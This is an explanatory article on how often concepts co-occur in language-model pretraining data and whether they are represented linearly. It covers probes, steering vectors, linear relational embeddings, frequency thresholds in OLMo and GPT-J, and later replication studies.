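# How Often a Concept Appears in Training Data and How Linearly a Model Represents It

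## What is a linear representation, and how is a concept's training frequency counted?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a whole word or a fragment of a longer, rarer word. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's top answer.

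A language model learns facts during pretraining rather than having them programmed in. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, called the pretraining data, while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to make each prediction a little better. A model that can complete "The capital of France is" learned to do so from text in which people mentioned France and Paris.

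Researchers have found that some concepts and facts take a form in a language model's hidden states that is simple enough to read or change with elementary algebra, while others that the model handles just as accurately do not. One proposed explanation is that words that appear often in the pretraining data, and often appear together, may end up with the simple form. Testing this requires a measurable definition of "simple form" and a way to count words in trillions of tokens, both of which are harder than they sound.

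### What "linear" can mean

The simple form is usually called a linear representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025, and found that the papers disagree on what it means. "Linear representation" can refer to at least three different things.

One kind of linear representation is a direction in a model's hidden states that can be used to read a property of the text. To find it, a researcher collects hidden states at one layer from sentences with and without the property, say positive sentiment, and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to tell them apart. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If it can also tell new sentences apart,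 the property is linearly readable at that layer.

A linear representation can also be a direction that changes the model's output when added to its hidden states. For example, a researcher might average the hidden states for cheerful sentences, subtract the average for gloomy ones, and add the difference to the model's hidden states while it generates text. If the text becomes more cheerful, the difference works as a steering vector. A well-known case in the survey is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

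*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. A change of units shows why. Suppose we re-express the hidden states so that the first number is ten times larger, and adjust the rest of the network so that its behaviour stays the same. A steering vector that added 1 to the first number must now add 10. A probe that gave the first number a weight of 1 must now give it a weight of 0.1 to produce the same total. Because the same change of units affects the two lists in opposite ways, we can't get one from the other unless we also choose how to measure lengths and angles.

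Probing and steering also provide different evidence. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that information about the property is present in a readable form, but not that the model relies on it. A flexible enough probe can even learn the task by itself, so careful studies add control tasks. Steering provides evidence about use because researchers intervene in the computation and observe the result.

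The third sense of "linear" applies to relations between things, such as "capital of", which maps France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, rather than to properties that a sentence has more or less of. "Capital of" is linear in this sense if multiplying the hidden state of any country by the same matrix and adding the same vector gives the hidden state from which the model produces its capital. Most of the research on frequency uses this sense because a relation comes with a list of word pairs that researchers can look up in the pretraining data.

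None of the three holds for a model as a whole. Lee and colleagues say that a claim of linearity must name a model, layer, feature and dataset. Their survey gives the example of a small network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes trained to read whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes trained to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 percent of the time, so the board was linearly readable under that description. Some features don't fit a single direction under any description anyone has tried. For example, several models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

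### From subject to object in one step

The standard way to test whether a model represents a relation linearly comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). The paper adapts an older idea, the linear relational embedding (LRE), and shows how to extract one from a language model without training anything new.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The subject is Miles Davis and the object is "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token at some middle layer, by which point the model has already gathered a good deal of information about the man. Let o be the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Between the two lie many layers of complicated, non-linear computation. Call all of it F, so that o = F(s). The hypothesis is that for a given relation

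F(s) ≈ Ws + b,

where W is a matrix and b a constant vector, the same for every subject.

To find W, Hernandez and colleagues used the Jacobian, which is the slope of a function that has many inputs and many outputs. It is a table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j tells how fast the i-th number of o changes when we nudge the j-th number of s and leave everything else alone. Near one particular subject s₀, with Jacobian J, the function behaves almost like its tangent:

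F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀).

That has the form Ws + b, but it is accurate only near s₀. So they computed the Jacobian and the constant term at eight example subjects, then averaged each to get W and b. If the model applies roughly the same linear function to all musicians, the eight tangents will nearly agree and their average will work for a ninth musician. Otherwise, the average will be a poor approximation for any musician.

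In practice, W predicts changes that are too small. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the predicted and actual change between two subjects, the actual change was about four times larger for country capitals. They attribute this partly to layer normalization, a step inside the network that rescales vectors to a standard size and so hides changes in magnitude. To correct for it, they multiply W by a scale factor, β, so the map becomes βWs + b. They fitted one β for each model, and the best value for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 2.25.

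Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain beta's effect by letting it scale part of the constant as well. The map then equals the average final state of the example subjects plus beta times a term for how the new subject differs from them. When beta is small, the average outweighs this difference, and the map returns nearly the same object for every subject. In Hernandez and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the map agreed with the model an average of 43 percent of the time at a beta of 1 and 59 percent at 2.25. With beta at zero, the map ignored the subject but still agreed 17 percent of the time, because in some relations one answer is right for many subjects.

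That rate of agreement is faithfulness, the first of their two metrics. They feed each new subject's hidden state to the map, convert the result into a top answer, and count how often it matches the model's own top answer. Faithfulness doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a map that reproduced all of the model's answers, including its mistakes, would be perfectly faithful.

The causality score runs the map backwards. Suppose we want the model to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. Take the final state o′ that the model reaches for a guitarist, work out how far it lies from the trumpeter's o, and use the inverse of W to translate that gap into a change in the subject's hidden state:

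Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The test adds Δs to s, runs the rest of the model as usual, and checks whether the model's top answer is now "guitar". The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. Computing Δs with a plain inverse of W would magnify the noise in its weakest directions, so Hernandez and colleagues kept only the strongest ones. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) prefer this score to faithfulness because a linear approximation can easily imitate a half-trained model that gives the same answer to everything. They also fitted a separate beta for each relation so that no relation would be at a disadvantage.

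### A worked example in two dimensions

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see how the method succeeds and fails. The numbers here are invented. Take the relation from a country to its language, with only two possible answers. The model answers "Spanish" if the first number of the final state is larger and "French" if the second is. Let the model's true computation be

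F(x, y) = (x, y²),

which is linear in the first number and curved in the second. Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2y).

We fit the map on two examples. Cuba has the hidden state (2, 1), which F sends to (2, 1), so the answer is Spanish. Senegal has (1, 2), which F sends to (1, 4), so the answer is French. The Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) at Cuba, and (1, 0) and (0, 4) at Senegal. Their average, W, has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). Subtracting each Jacobian times its hidden state from F's output leaves (0, −1) for Cuba and (0, −4) for Senegal, which average to b = (0, −2.5). With beta left at 1, the map sends (x, y) to (x, 3y − 2.5). We next try it on three new countries.

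| Country | Hidden state | Model's final state | Map's output | Model's answer | Map's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0.5) | Spanish | Spanish |
| Gabon | (1, 3) | (1, 9) | (1, 6.5) | French | French |
| Monaco | (1, −2) | (1, 4) | (1, −8.5) | French | Spanish |

Faithfulness is two out of three. The map's values for Colombia and Gabon are also wrong, but not by enough to change the answer. For Monaco, the error does change the answer. The model squares the second number, so −2 and 2 give the same result and Monaco reaches the same final state as Senegal, which no straight line through the two examples could reproduce.

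Editing gives the same result. To turn Colombia's answer into French, we take Senegal's final state (1, 4) as the target. The gap from (3, 1) is (−2, 3). The inverse of W divides the second number by 3, so Δs = (−2, 1), and Colombia's hidden state becomes (1, 2). The model sends that to (1, 4) and answers French. To turn Monaco's answer into Spanish, we use Cuba's (2, 1) as the target. The gap is (1, −3), the change is (1, −1), and the new hidden state is (2, −3). The model sends that to (2, 9) and still answers French, because the edit moved the second number of the final state from 4 to 9, away from the target of 1.

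Real linear maps fail in similar ways. Rohweder and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model gave every capital correctly, but the linear map reproduced only 12. The map's errors on capitals and largest cities included Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan.

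### Why some relations and not others?

Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, grammatical pairs, everyday associations and stereotypes. The map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48 percent of the relations, but hardly worked in others. A selection of their results for GPT-J shows the range.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality score |
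|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Product to company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
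| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps only on facts that the model gets right, so wrong answers cannot explain the low scores. GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but it does not get from company to name by anything resembling a single matrix.

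Other models show a similar pattern. The ranking of relations in GPT-J correlates at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2 XL and at 0.71 with the ranking in LLaMA-13B. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar range in OLMo 3 7B, released years later, from 0.05 for chief executives to 1.00 for the languages of countries.

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the lowest faithfulness tend to have people or companies as answers, and suggested that the set of possible answers may be too large to encode linearly at a single layer. The number of answers probably explains part of the difference in faithfulness, since a relation with two possible answers is easier to match by luck than one with 968. But comparatives have more distinct answers than constellations do, and score more than twice as high. Native languages have a faithfulness of 0.65 and product makers 0.31, though both have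 30 answers.

Some of the scores may also be unreliable, because both metrics use only the first token of the answer. Just over half of the 69 universities in the dataset have a first token that no other university shares, so a map can score well on this relation by repeatedly producing "University". The problem was worse for two relations whose answers are years. Rohweder and colleagues measured perfect faithfulness for both on OLMo 3 7B, then found that the model and the map were agreeing on the space before the digits. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores dropped to 0.74 and 0.79. Errors of this size matter for individual relations, but they hardly explain the large gap between capitals and chief executives.

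Merullo and colleagues proposed that much of the gulf comes down to how often subject and object appear together in the pretraining data.

### Counting words in a training corpus

Researchers count a concept's training frequency in two ways. A single-term count is the number of times "France" appears, or the number of documents that contain it. A co-occurrence count, or joint count, is the number of documents or training sequences that contain both "France" and "Paris". Dividing the joint count by the count for "France" gives the share of texts mentioning France that also mention Paris, which corrects for famous countries appearing alongside many other terms.

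Counting is difficult because the datasets are so large. The Pile, the public dataset used to train GPT-J, holds about 286 billion tokens in 211 million documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that makes ten such collections searchable. The tool uses an inverted index, which stores a list of the documents that contain each word, much as the index of a book lists pages. To find a joint count for two words, the tool counts the documents that appear on both lists.

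Documents are an awkward unit for counting co-occurrences, however. The longest one in The Pile is an entire encyclopedia of the social sciences, with more than 28 million tokens, and a document count treats any two words in it as co-occurring. But training software cuts the data into fixed-length sequences that the model processes separately, so the model never processes a word on the first page together with a word on the last.

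Merullo and colleagues therefore wrote a second tool, Batch Search, which counts two terms together only if they fall in the same training sequence. It requires the exact order in which a model received its data. OLMo's developers make that order available, but it was not accessible for GPT-J, so the researchers used document counts for that model. Batch Search can also give the count up to any point in training. Searching for some 10,000 terms in about two trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 processors. Counting by sequence instead of by document made little difference to the totals. The two tools' counts correlated at 0.99, and the sequence counts were about 6 percent lower. Sequence counts can still include pairs of words from unrelated texts, because many training set-ups pack several short documents into one sequence.

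Duplicate documents complicate counting with either tool. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in The Pile are duplicates, partly because its makers repeated some sources on purpose. Counting every copy seems right because the model is trained on all of them, but a bare count treats a hundred copies of one page the same as a hundred different pages, even though the model may not learn the same things from them.

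A bigger source of error is that these tools match strings, while researchers want to count mentions of a particular entity. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses every passage that says only "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", but adding "Buffalo" to the search also returns passages about the city. In their tests, the precision of string search (the share of retrieved passages that concerned the right entity) fell as low as 27 percent as the searches went deeper, while an index that links each mention to a specific entity stayed above 97 percent. Few corpora have such links, so most frequency studies use string search. Rohweder and colleagues, for instance, matched literal names, with no aliases and no limit on how far apart in a document the two names could be.

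Ambiguous names also cause errors inside the model. When Rohweder and colleagues examined what OLMo 3 7B associates with the actor Barry Sobel, they found "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. The model associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with machining, apparently because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. For names like these, even a correct count for the intended person or star might be the wrong number to use, because the model associates the name with something else.

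### Does a joint count measure a fact?

Even a perfect joint count would include passages that mention both names without stating how they are related. A report on a bicycle race, for example, can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. Assuming that a passage containing two related names expresses their relation is an old shortcut in language processing, called distant supervision. Merullo and colleagues defend it by pointing to *T-REx* (2018), a dataset in which Hady Elsahar and colleagues used automatic matching to link facts from the database Wikidata to text. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), T-REx covers 11 million facts and 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, and its three matching methods were right 98, 96 and 88 percent of the time on a test set.

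Those figures are good, but they come from encyclopedia abstracts, which are short and full of facts about their subject. Even there, *FactNet* (2026) notes that the matching sometimes goes wrong in sentences that mention several entities. Training sequences from the open web are longer and much less focused, so the share of joint mentions that state the fact is surely lower. Nobody has shown that it is equally low for every relation. This matters more than the lower share itself, because joint counts would still rank the relations correctly if the share were constant.

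The proxy fails for some relations. Merullo and colleagues restricted their main analysis to factual relations, and warn against reading too much into counts for the others. One of the everyday associations in the dataset pairs "researching history" with "historian", and the number of texts that contain both strings is a poor measure of how often the idea of a historian appears in a model's training data. Joint counts also cannot separate relations that share pairs. Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France, so every joint mention of Paris and France counts towards both facts, even if the writer meant only one or neither.

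### Why studies use logarithms

A few words make up much of any text, while very many others hardly appear. If we rank the words of a large English text by frequency, the second word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and the word at rank n about 1/n times as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and a distribution with this shape is called Zipfian. If the top word appears a million times, the word at rank 1,000 should appear about 1,000 times and the word at rank 100,000 about ten times.

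Names also vary widely in how often they appear. In Merullo and colleagues' counts for The Pile, "Australia" appears about 3.6 million times, "Princess Diana" 27,094 times and the constellation "Boötes" 2,817 times. On an ordinary axis, the last two would nearly overlap close to zero. Researchers therefore use logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal steps. In base ten, the three counts become 6.6, 4.4 and 3.4. Using logarithms also assumes that going from 10 mentions to 100 affects learning about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. This is more plausible than assuming, as raw counts would, that 90 extra mentions have the same effect for an obscure star as for Australia.

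When a study needs one number for a whole relation, averaging the raw counts can make the relation look common because of a single frequent pair. For example, if a relation has nine pairs whose members appear together 10 times each and one pair whose members appear together 100,000 times, the average count is 10,009, which is far from the count for any pair. Taking logarithms before averaging gives a result that corresponds to about 25, much closer to the typical pair. Taking the logarithm after averaging does not help, because it leaves the ranking of relations unchanged.

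## Are facts that appear together more often encoded more linearly?

Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on three open models whose training data anyone can search. Two of them, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, are predecessors of OLMo 3 with about one and seven billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on a public collection called Dolma. The third, GPT-J, was trained on The Pile. For each relation, the researchers compared the causality score of its LRE with the average joint count of its subject-object pairs. If repetition helps produce linear structure, relations with higher counts should also have higher scores.

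They started with the 25 factual relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, which contain 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. They dropped one relation, from landmarks to continents, because the answer was Antarctica for 74 percent of the landmarks. The other 24 include relations from countries to their currencies, musicians to their instruments, companies to their chief executives, and Pokémon to their evolved forms.

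The OLMo developers also saved copies of their models, called checkpoints, at many points during training. Merullo and colleagues could therefore use eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, and count how often each pair had appeared together by each one. For GPT-J, they had only the finished model and counts for the whole dataset.

Hernandez and colleagues fitted their maps only on facts that the model answered correctly. This is difficult at early checkpoints, because a model that has read only 41 billion tokens still gets many of the facts wrong. Merullo and colleagues compared maps fitted on eight correct examples with maps fitted on eight incorrect ones and found no notable difference in quality, so they could use the same eight examples at every checkpoint. They also searched for the layer that gave each relation its best causality score. A badly chosen layer is therefore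 unlikely to explain a low score, but the search also makes every score somewhat optimistic.

### Joint counts against single counts

In the OLMo models, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the joint count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own count and 0.59 for the object's. When squared, these correlations give the share of the variation in causality that a straight line accounts for, which is about 67 percent for joint counts, 44 percent for subject counts and 35 percent for object counts.

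So how often the two names appear together seems to matter, beyond how common each name is. A company's name and an executive's name can both be common on the web but rarely appear on the same page. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of co-occurrence. Two names can't appear together more often than either appears at all, so relations with high joint counts also tend to have high individual counts.

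Causality also correlated more strongly with joint counts than with accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly after five worked examples in the prompt. In OLMo-7B, the correlation between causality and accuracy was 0.74. If linear structure were just another sign that a model knows a relation well, we would expect accuracy to predict causality better than joint counts do.

It is less clear how far the 0.82 correlation generalizes. Rohweder and colleagues later found a correlation of only 0.46 in OLMo 3 7B, though they measured faithfulness instead of causality.

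### Which threshold belongs to which model?

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality score is above 0.9. For each model, they looked for the joint count above which the average score exceeds 0.9.

| Model | Average joint count |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract differs from this table. It gives the thresholds for "OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6B)" as 1,000 and 2,000 "respectively", which assigns the lower number to OLMo-7B. Merullo and colleagues' conference poster for the paper matches the table. An earlier abstract from the project, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives a single range of 1,000 to 2,000 for both models. The table is more reliable because it lists an exact number beside each model, and the order in the later abstract is probably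 a mistake.

The three thresholds are less precise than they look. The horizontal axis of the plots is the natural logarithm of the joint count, and the thresholds are almost exactly e to the power of 7.0, 7.6 and 8.4, so the researchers probably located them in steps of a tenth on that axis. One such step changes the count by about 10 percent, so "1,998" is best read as "roughly 2,000".

The thresholds apply to whole relations, because the joint count is an average over all the pairs in a relation. A model that has read a particular fact 2,000 times doesn't necessarily store it linearly. A relation can also pass the threshold when some of its pairs rarely appear together, and the LRE may or may not work for those pairs. The causality of 0.9 is an average over the relations above the threshold, so a single one of them could score somewhat lower.

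OLMo-1B needed more than twice as many joint mentions as OLMo-7B. Perhaps larger models need less repetition to form the same structure, but Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to tell. GPT-J is harder to compare because it learned from a different and much smaller dataset. Its threshold amounts to nearly four joint mentions per billion tokens of The Pile, whereas OLMo-7B's amounts to about one per billion tokens of Dolma. The two thresholds are closer as counts than as rates, as we would expect if the number of exposures matters more than their share of the text. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which differ in both dataset and counting method.

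### Does the number of exposures matter, or the stage of training?

As training goes on, a model processes more mentions of France and Paris, but its weights also settle, its grammar improves and it learns millions of other facts. Linear structure might depend on these general changes. For example, a network might first memorize each capital separately and only after hundreds of billions of tokens reorganize them into a form that one matrix can describe. In that case, no relation would be linear early in training, however common it was.

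The exposure hypothesis instead predicts that relations become linear one after another, in order of frequency, and that the number of joint mentions at which they do so stays the same. For OLMo-7B, that threshold is 2,000. If mentions are spread evenly through the training data, a relation whose pairs appear together 100,000 times on average in 2 trillion tokens will have reached the threshold by the first checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens. A relation with 10,000 joint mentions will reach it at around 400 billion tokens, and a relation with 2,000 only at the end of training.

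Merullo and colleagues found a pattern much like this. Relations above the threshold had very high causality scores at every checkpoint, including the one at 41 billion tokens, when the model had processed about a fiftieth of its total training text. The model's general maturity therefore can't explain those high scores. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a related result for recall. The model was more likely to answer correctly when a fact appeared more often in the data, and this link emerged early in pretraining and grew stronger later.

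This rules out the idea that linear structure comes only from long training, but it is weaker evidence that the count itself is responsible. Comparing relations at a single checkpoint holds the amount of training fixed, but the relations differ in many ways besides frequency. Of the five relations that the researchers highlighted in their plots, country to largest city had the best final score, and it involves well-known places and a limited set of answers. Star to constellation had the worst, and it involves obscure and confusing names. Following one relation across checkpoints removes those differences, but its count rises along with the amount of training. Combining the two comparisons helps, because a common relation early in training can have the same count as a rarer one much later, but the two relations may still differ in other ways.

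### Relations that don't fit

The clearest case of knowledge without linear structure is the relation from stars to constellations. OLMo-7B answered 84 percent of these questions correctly when given five examples, but only 44 percent of the edits based on the LRE worked. The stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the dataset, roughly a hundredth of the model's threshold. Evidently, that can be enough for a model to recall a fact but not to handle the whole relation through one linear map. The relation is still partly linear, since the 0.9 cutoff divides a continuous range of scores and 44 percent is well above zero.

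The relation between foods and their countries of origin showed the opposite imbalance for part of training, with a causality score of 65 percent and accuracy of only 42 percent at one stage. An edit can succeed even when the model's original answer is wrong, because it only has to change the answer from one country to another. A model could therefore represent foods and countries in an orderly way and still link many foods to the wrong country. The gap closed as training continued. In the finished model, causality and accuracy differed by an average of 11 percentage points across relations.

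These cases show that a model can have high accuracy on a relation without having a good LRE, or develop a good LRE before its accuracy is high. For most relations, though, accuracy and causality scores ended up close together, so a researcher could often guess a model's causality score fairly well from its accuracy alone.

Merullo and colleagues also tried eight everyday relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the tool for a task and whether a word is positive or negative. For these, the correlation between joint counts and causality in OLMo-7B was only 0.42. Much of the drop could be because joint counts are a weak proxy for everyday knowledge, although the researchers think the count for "coconut" and "brown" may be reasonably informative. Frequency may also matter less for everyday knowledge. These data don't show which explanation is right, and a correlation of 0.42 across eight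 relations is very uncertain.

The abstract says that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold. This means that relations with counts above the threshold reliably have high causality scores, but some relations with lower counts do too. Passing the threshold was therefore sufficient for a linear representation in these models, but not necessary. Linear structure becomes less dependable below the threshold, but the evidence doesn't show that rarely mentioned concepts never become linear.

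### Guessing the counts from the model

If common facts leave a recognizable linear structure in a model, it should be possible to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data by examining the finished model. This would be useful because many companies release a model's weights but not its data. For example, Merullo and colleagues suggest that someone might check whether a model was trained on Java code by looking for linear representations of relations specific to Java. They did not try this, but they did test whether measurements of linearity contain any information about how often terms appeared in the data.

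The predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a score is above 0.6, and then outputs a number. The forest's inputs described how OLMo-7B handled one fact, such as that John Lennon was a member of the Beatles. From these, it estimated how often the object, or the pair, appeared in the training data.

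The researchers compared two sets of inputs. The basic set contained the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and its accuracy on the prompt over five trials. These might well reveal frequency, since a model should be more confident about things it has read often. The larger set added four measurements from the LRE:

- its faithfulness
- the probability that it gave to the correct answer
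- the causality score under a softer criterion
- the causality score counting only edits that put the intended answer first

Terms within one relation often have similar counts, so a forest trained on some countries could have predicted the counts for others from the relation alone. To prevent this, the researchers held out one relation at a time, trained the forest on the others and tested it on the held-out relation. They also made sure that no objects in the test had appeared in training.

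A prediction counted as a success if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. This is a generous standard, since an estimate of 10,000 would be right for any count between 1,000 and 100,000. The forest met it for about 70 percent of objects with the LRE measurements, but did little better with the basic inputs than a guess based on the average count. The average error on the natural-log scale was 2.1 with the LRE measurements and 4.2 without them, so a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 8 with them and about 67 without.

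The poster by Merullo and colleagues gives some examples. The forest estimated that Brown University, where Emma Watson studied, appeared 57,867 times, and the true count was 80,660. It estimated 68,523 for the rupee (true count 36,055) and 575 for Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia (true count 1,603). All three estimates are successes by the factor-of-ten standard, but they are too imprecise to show whether a name appeared 600 times or 1,600.

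The researchers tested which inputs the forest relied on by shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. Shuffling the strict causality score lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and shuffling the combined faithfulness measurements lowered it by about 5. So the forest predicted frequency mainly from whether edits worked, which is also the measurement closest to the idea of a usable linear representation.

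### From one model to another

A method for estimating hidden training data has to work on a model whose data the researcher has not counted. Merullo and colleagues tested this by training the random forest on one model and evaluating it on the other, adjusting for the number of tokens each was trained on. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Count to predict | Trained on | Tested on | With LRE measurements | With answer probabilities and accuracy | Guessing the average |
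|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Object and subject together | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Object and subject together | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The most encouraging result is in the top row. A forest trained only on OLMo-7B estimated GPT-J's object counts nearly as well as OLMo-7B's own, and was correct more than twice as often as a guess at the average. A forest trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B beat that guess by only 8 percentage points, which is less than the variation between test runs. A researcher with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which of these cases applied.

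The success rates for joint counts are the highest in the table, but so are the rates for guessing the average, because joint counts cluster in a narrow range where almost any sensible guess comes within a factor of ten. When the forest was trained on GPT-J and predicted joint counts for OLMo-7B, it beat the average by one percentage point. In the tests within OLMo-7B, its lead was also within one standard deviation.

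This can be true even though joint counts had the strongest correlation with causality, at 0.82. That correlation compares average scores and average counts for whole relations, and averaging removes a lot of noise. The forest has to estimate the count for a single pair in a relation it wasn't trained on. Object counts also vary far more, from thousands to millions, which leaves more room to improve on guessing the average.

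Some individual errors were very large. When the forest was trained on OLMo-7B and estimated counts for The Pile, it came within 20 percent of the true count for Australia, at about 3 million. For the constellation Boötes, it estimated 974,550, which is 346 times the true count of 2,817.

The errors for Princess Diana are more informative. Her name appears 27,094 times in The Pile. The forest estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, which is too low by a factor of less than five. It estimated 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother, which is too low by a factor of 207. The correct answer is the same in both cases, but the forest's inputs describe how the model handles a particular mother and son, and they evidently differed a great deal between the two brothers. Estimating a term's frequency this way would therefore require combining many facts about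 it, and there may not be many for rare terms.

The project's two abstracts give rather different impressions of these errors. The later one says the forest achieves "low error" on a different model. The earlier one, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, says that it can "noisily predict" counts and calls the signal "weak but significant", which better matches the size of the errors. Merullo and colleagues decline to promise that the method works outside the settings they tested, and they recommend combining it with other ways of inferring training data.

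Other methods answer different questions. Membership inference, the most common approach, tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training set. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a model's weights to select texts from a large collection that would make a good substitute for its finetuning data, the smaller dataset used to adapt a model after pretraining. A model trained on the selected texts sometimes performs nearly as well as the original, though the developers may have used different texts. Neither method estimates how often a known term appeared. Linear structure can be used to do this, but at present the estimates are only sometimes accurate to within a factor of ten.

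### Correlation without an intervention

The earlier abstract states that linear representations seem to form "as a result of consistent repeated occurrences". But in the full paper, Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions about exposure. To do so, they would have had to pretrain a model again on data in which some pairs appeared more or less often, and compare the results. This was too expensive for a model that reads 2 trillion tokens.

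Without such an experiment, something else could explain both the counts and the scores. Pairs that appear together often tend to involve famous people and places, which writers also mention in more varied sentences. That variety, rather than the count, could produce the linear structure. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the way a text presents a fact has little effect, but they did not test this. Their counting tool records the position of every match, so others could use it to examine the surrounding wording.

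The researchers offer the random forest as a partial substitute for the missing experiment. Its results show that the link between frequency and linear structure is regular enough to carry over to new relations and, to some extent, to another model. But they don't help establish that frequency causes linear structure, because a forest could predict counts equally well if fame or variety caused both.

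The distinction matters in practice. The paper's abstract suggests that developers might improve or control a model by adjusting its training data until chosen terms pass the threshold. If the count is the cause, a developer could add more text that mentions a pair together, but a thousand near-identical sentences might do very little if the cause is variety. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same counting method and did change how often names appeared, in models small enough to train repeatedly. However, it measured which of two names a model chose, not how linearly the model represented them.

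## Does the link between frequency and linearity survive newer tests?

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues tested the link between frequency and linearity in OLMo 3 7B, a newer model than the three that Merullo and colleagues studied. They fitted linear maps for 28 relations, all with named people, places or things as subjects. They also counted the documents in the model's published training data that contained the subject, the object or both. Faithfulness correlated most strongly with the number of documents containing the object (0.57), slightly less with the number containing both (0.46), and only weakly with the number containing the subject (0.14).

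The link survived, but it looks weaker than the earlier 0.82, and the joint count no longer has the highest correlation. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 28 relations. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.1 to 0.7 for the joint count and 0.25 to 0.8 for the object count, so we can't tell which count is more closely linked to linearity.

The best predictor in the study was a new measurement called the entity lens, which reached a correlation of 0.74 without using frequency counts or any information about the relation.

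### Can we compare 0.46 with 0.82?

The two figures are based on different measures. Merullo and colleagues correlated counts with causality, while Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness. A relation can score high on one and low on the other, as the city-to-country relation did in GPT-J.

A linear map can also raise its faithfulness score by repeating a common answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect across 28 relations and four models. Always giving the model's most common answer for a relation matched the model about 20 percent of the time, while linear maps fitted by regression matched it 53 to 56 percent of the time. A map could therefore get more than a third of the average score without any information about the subject.

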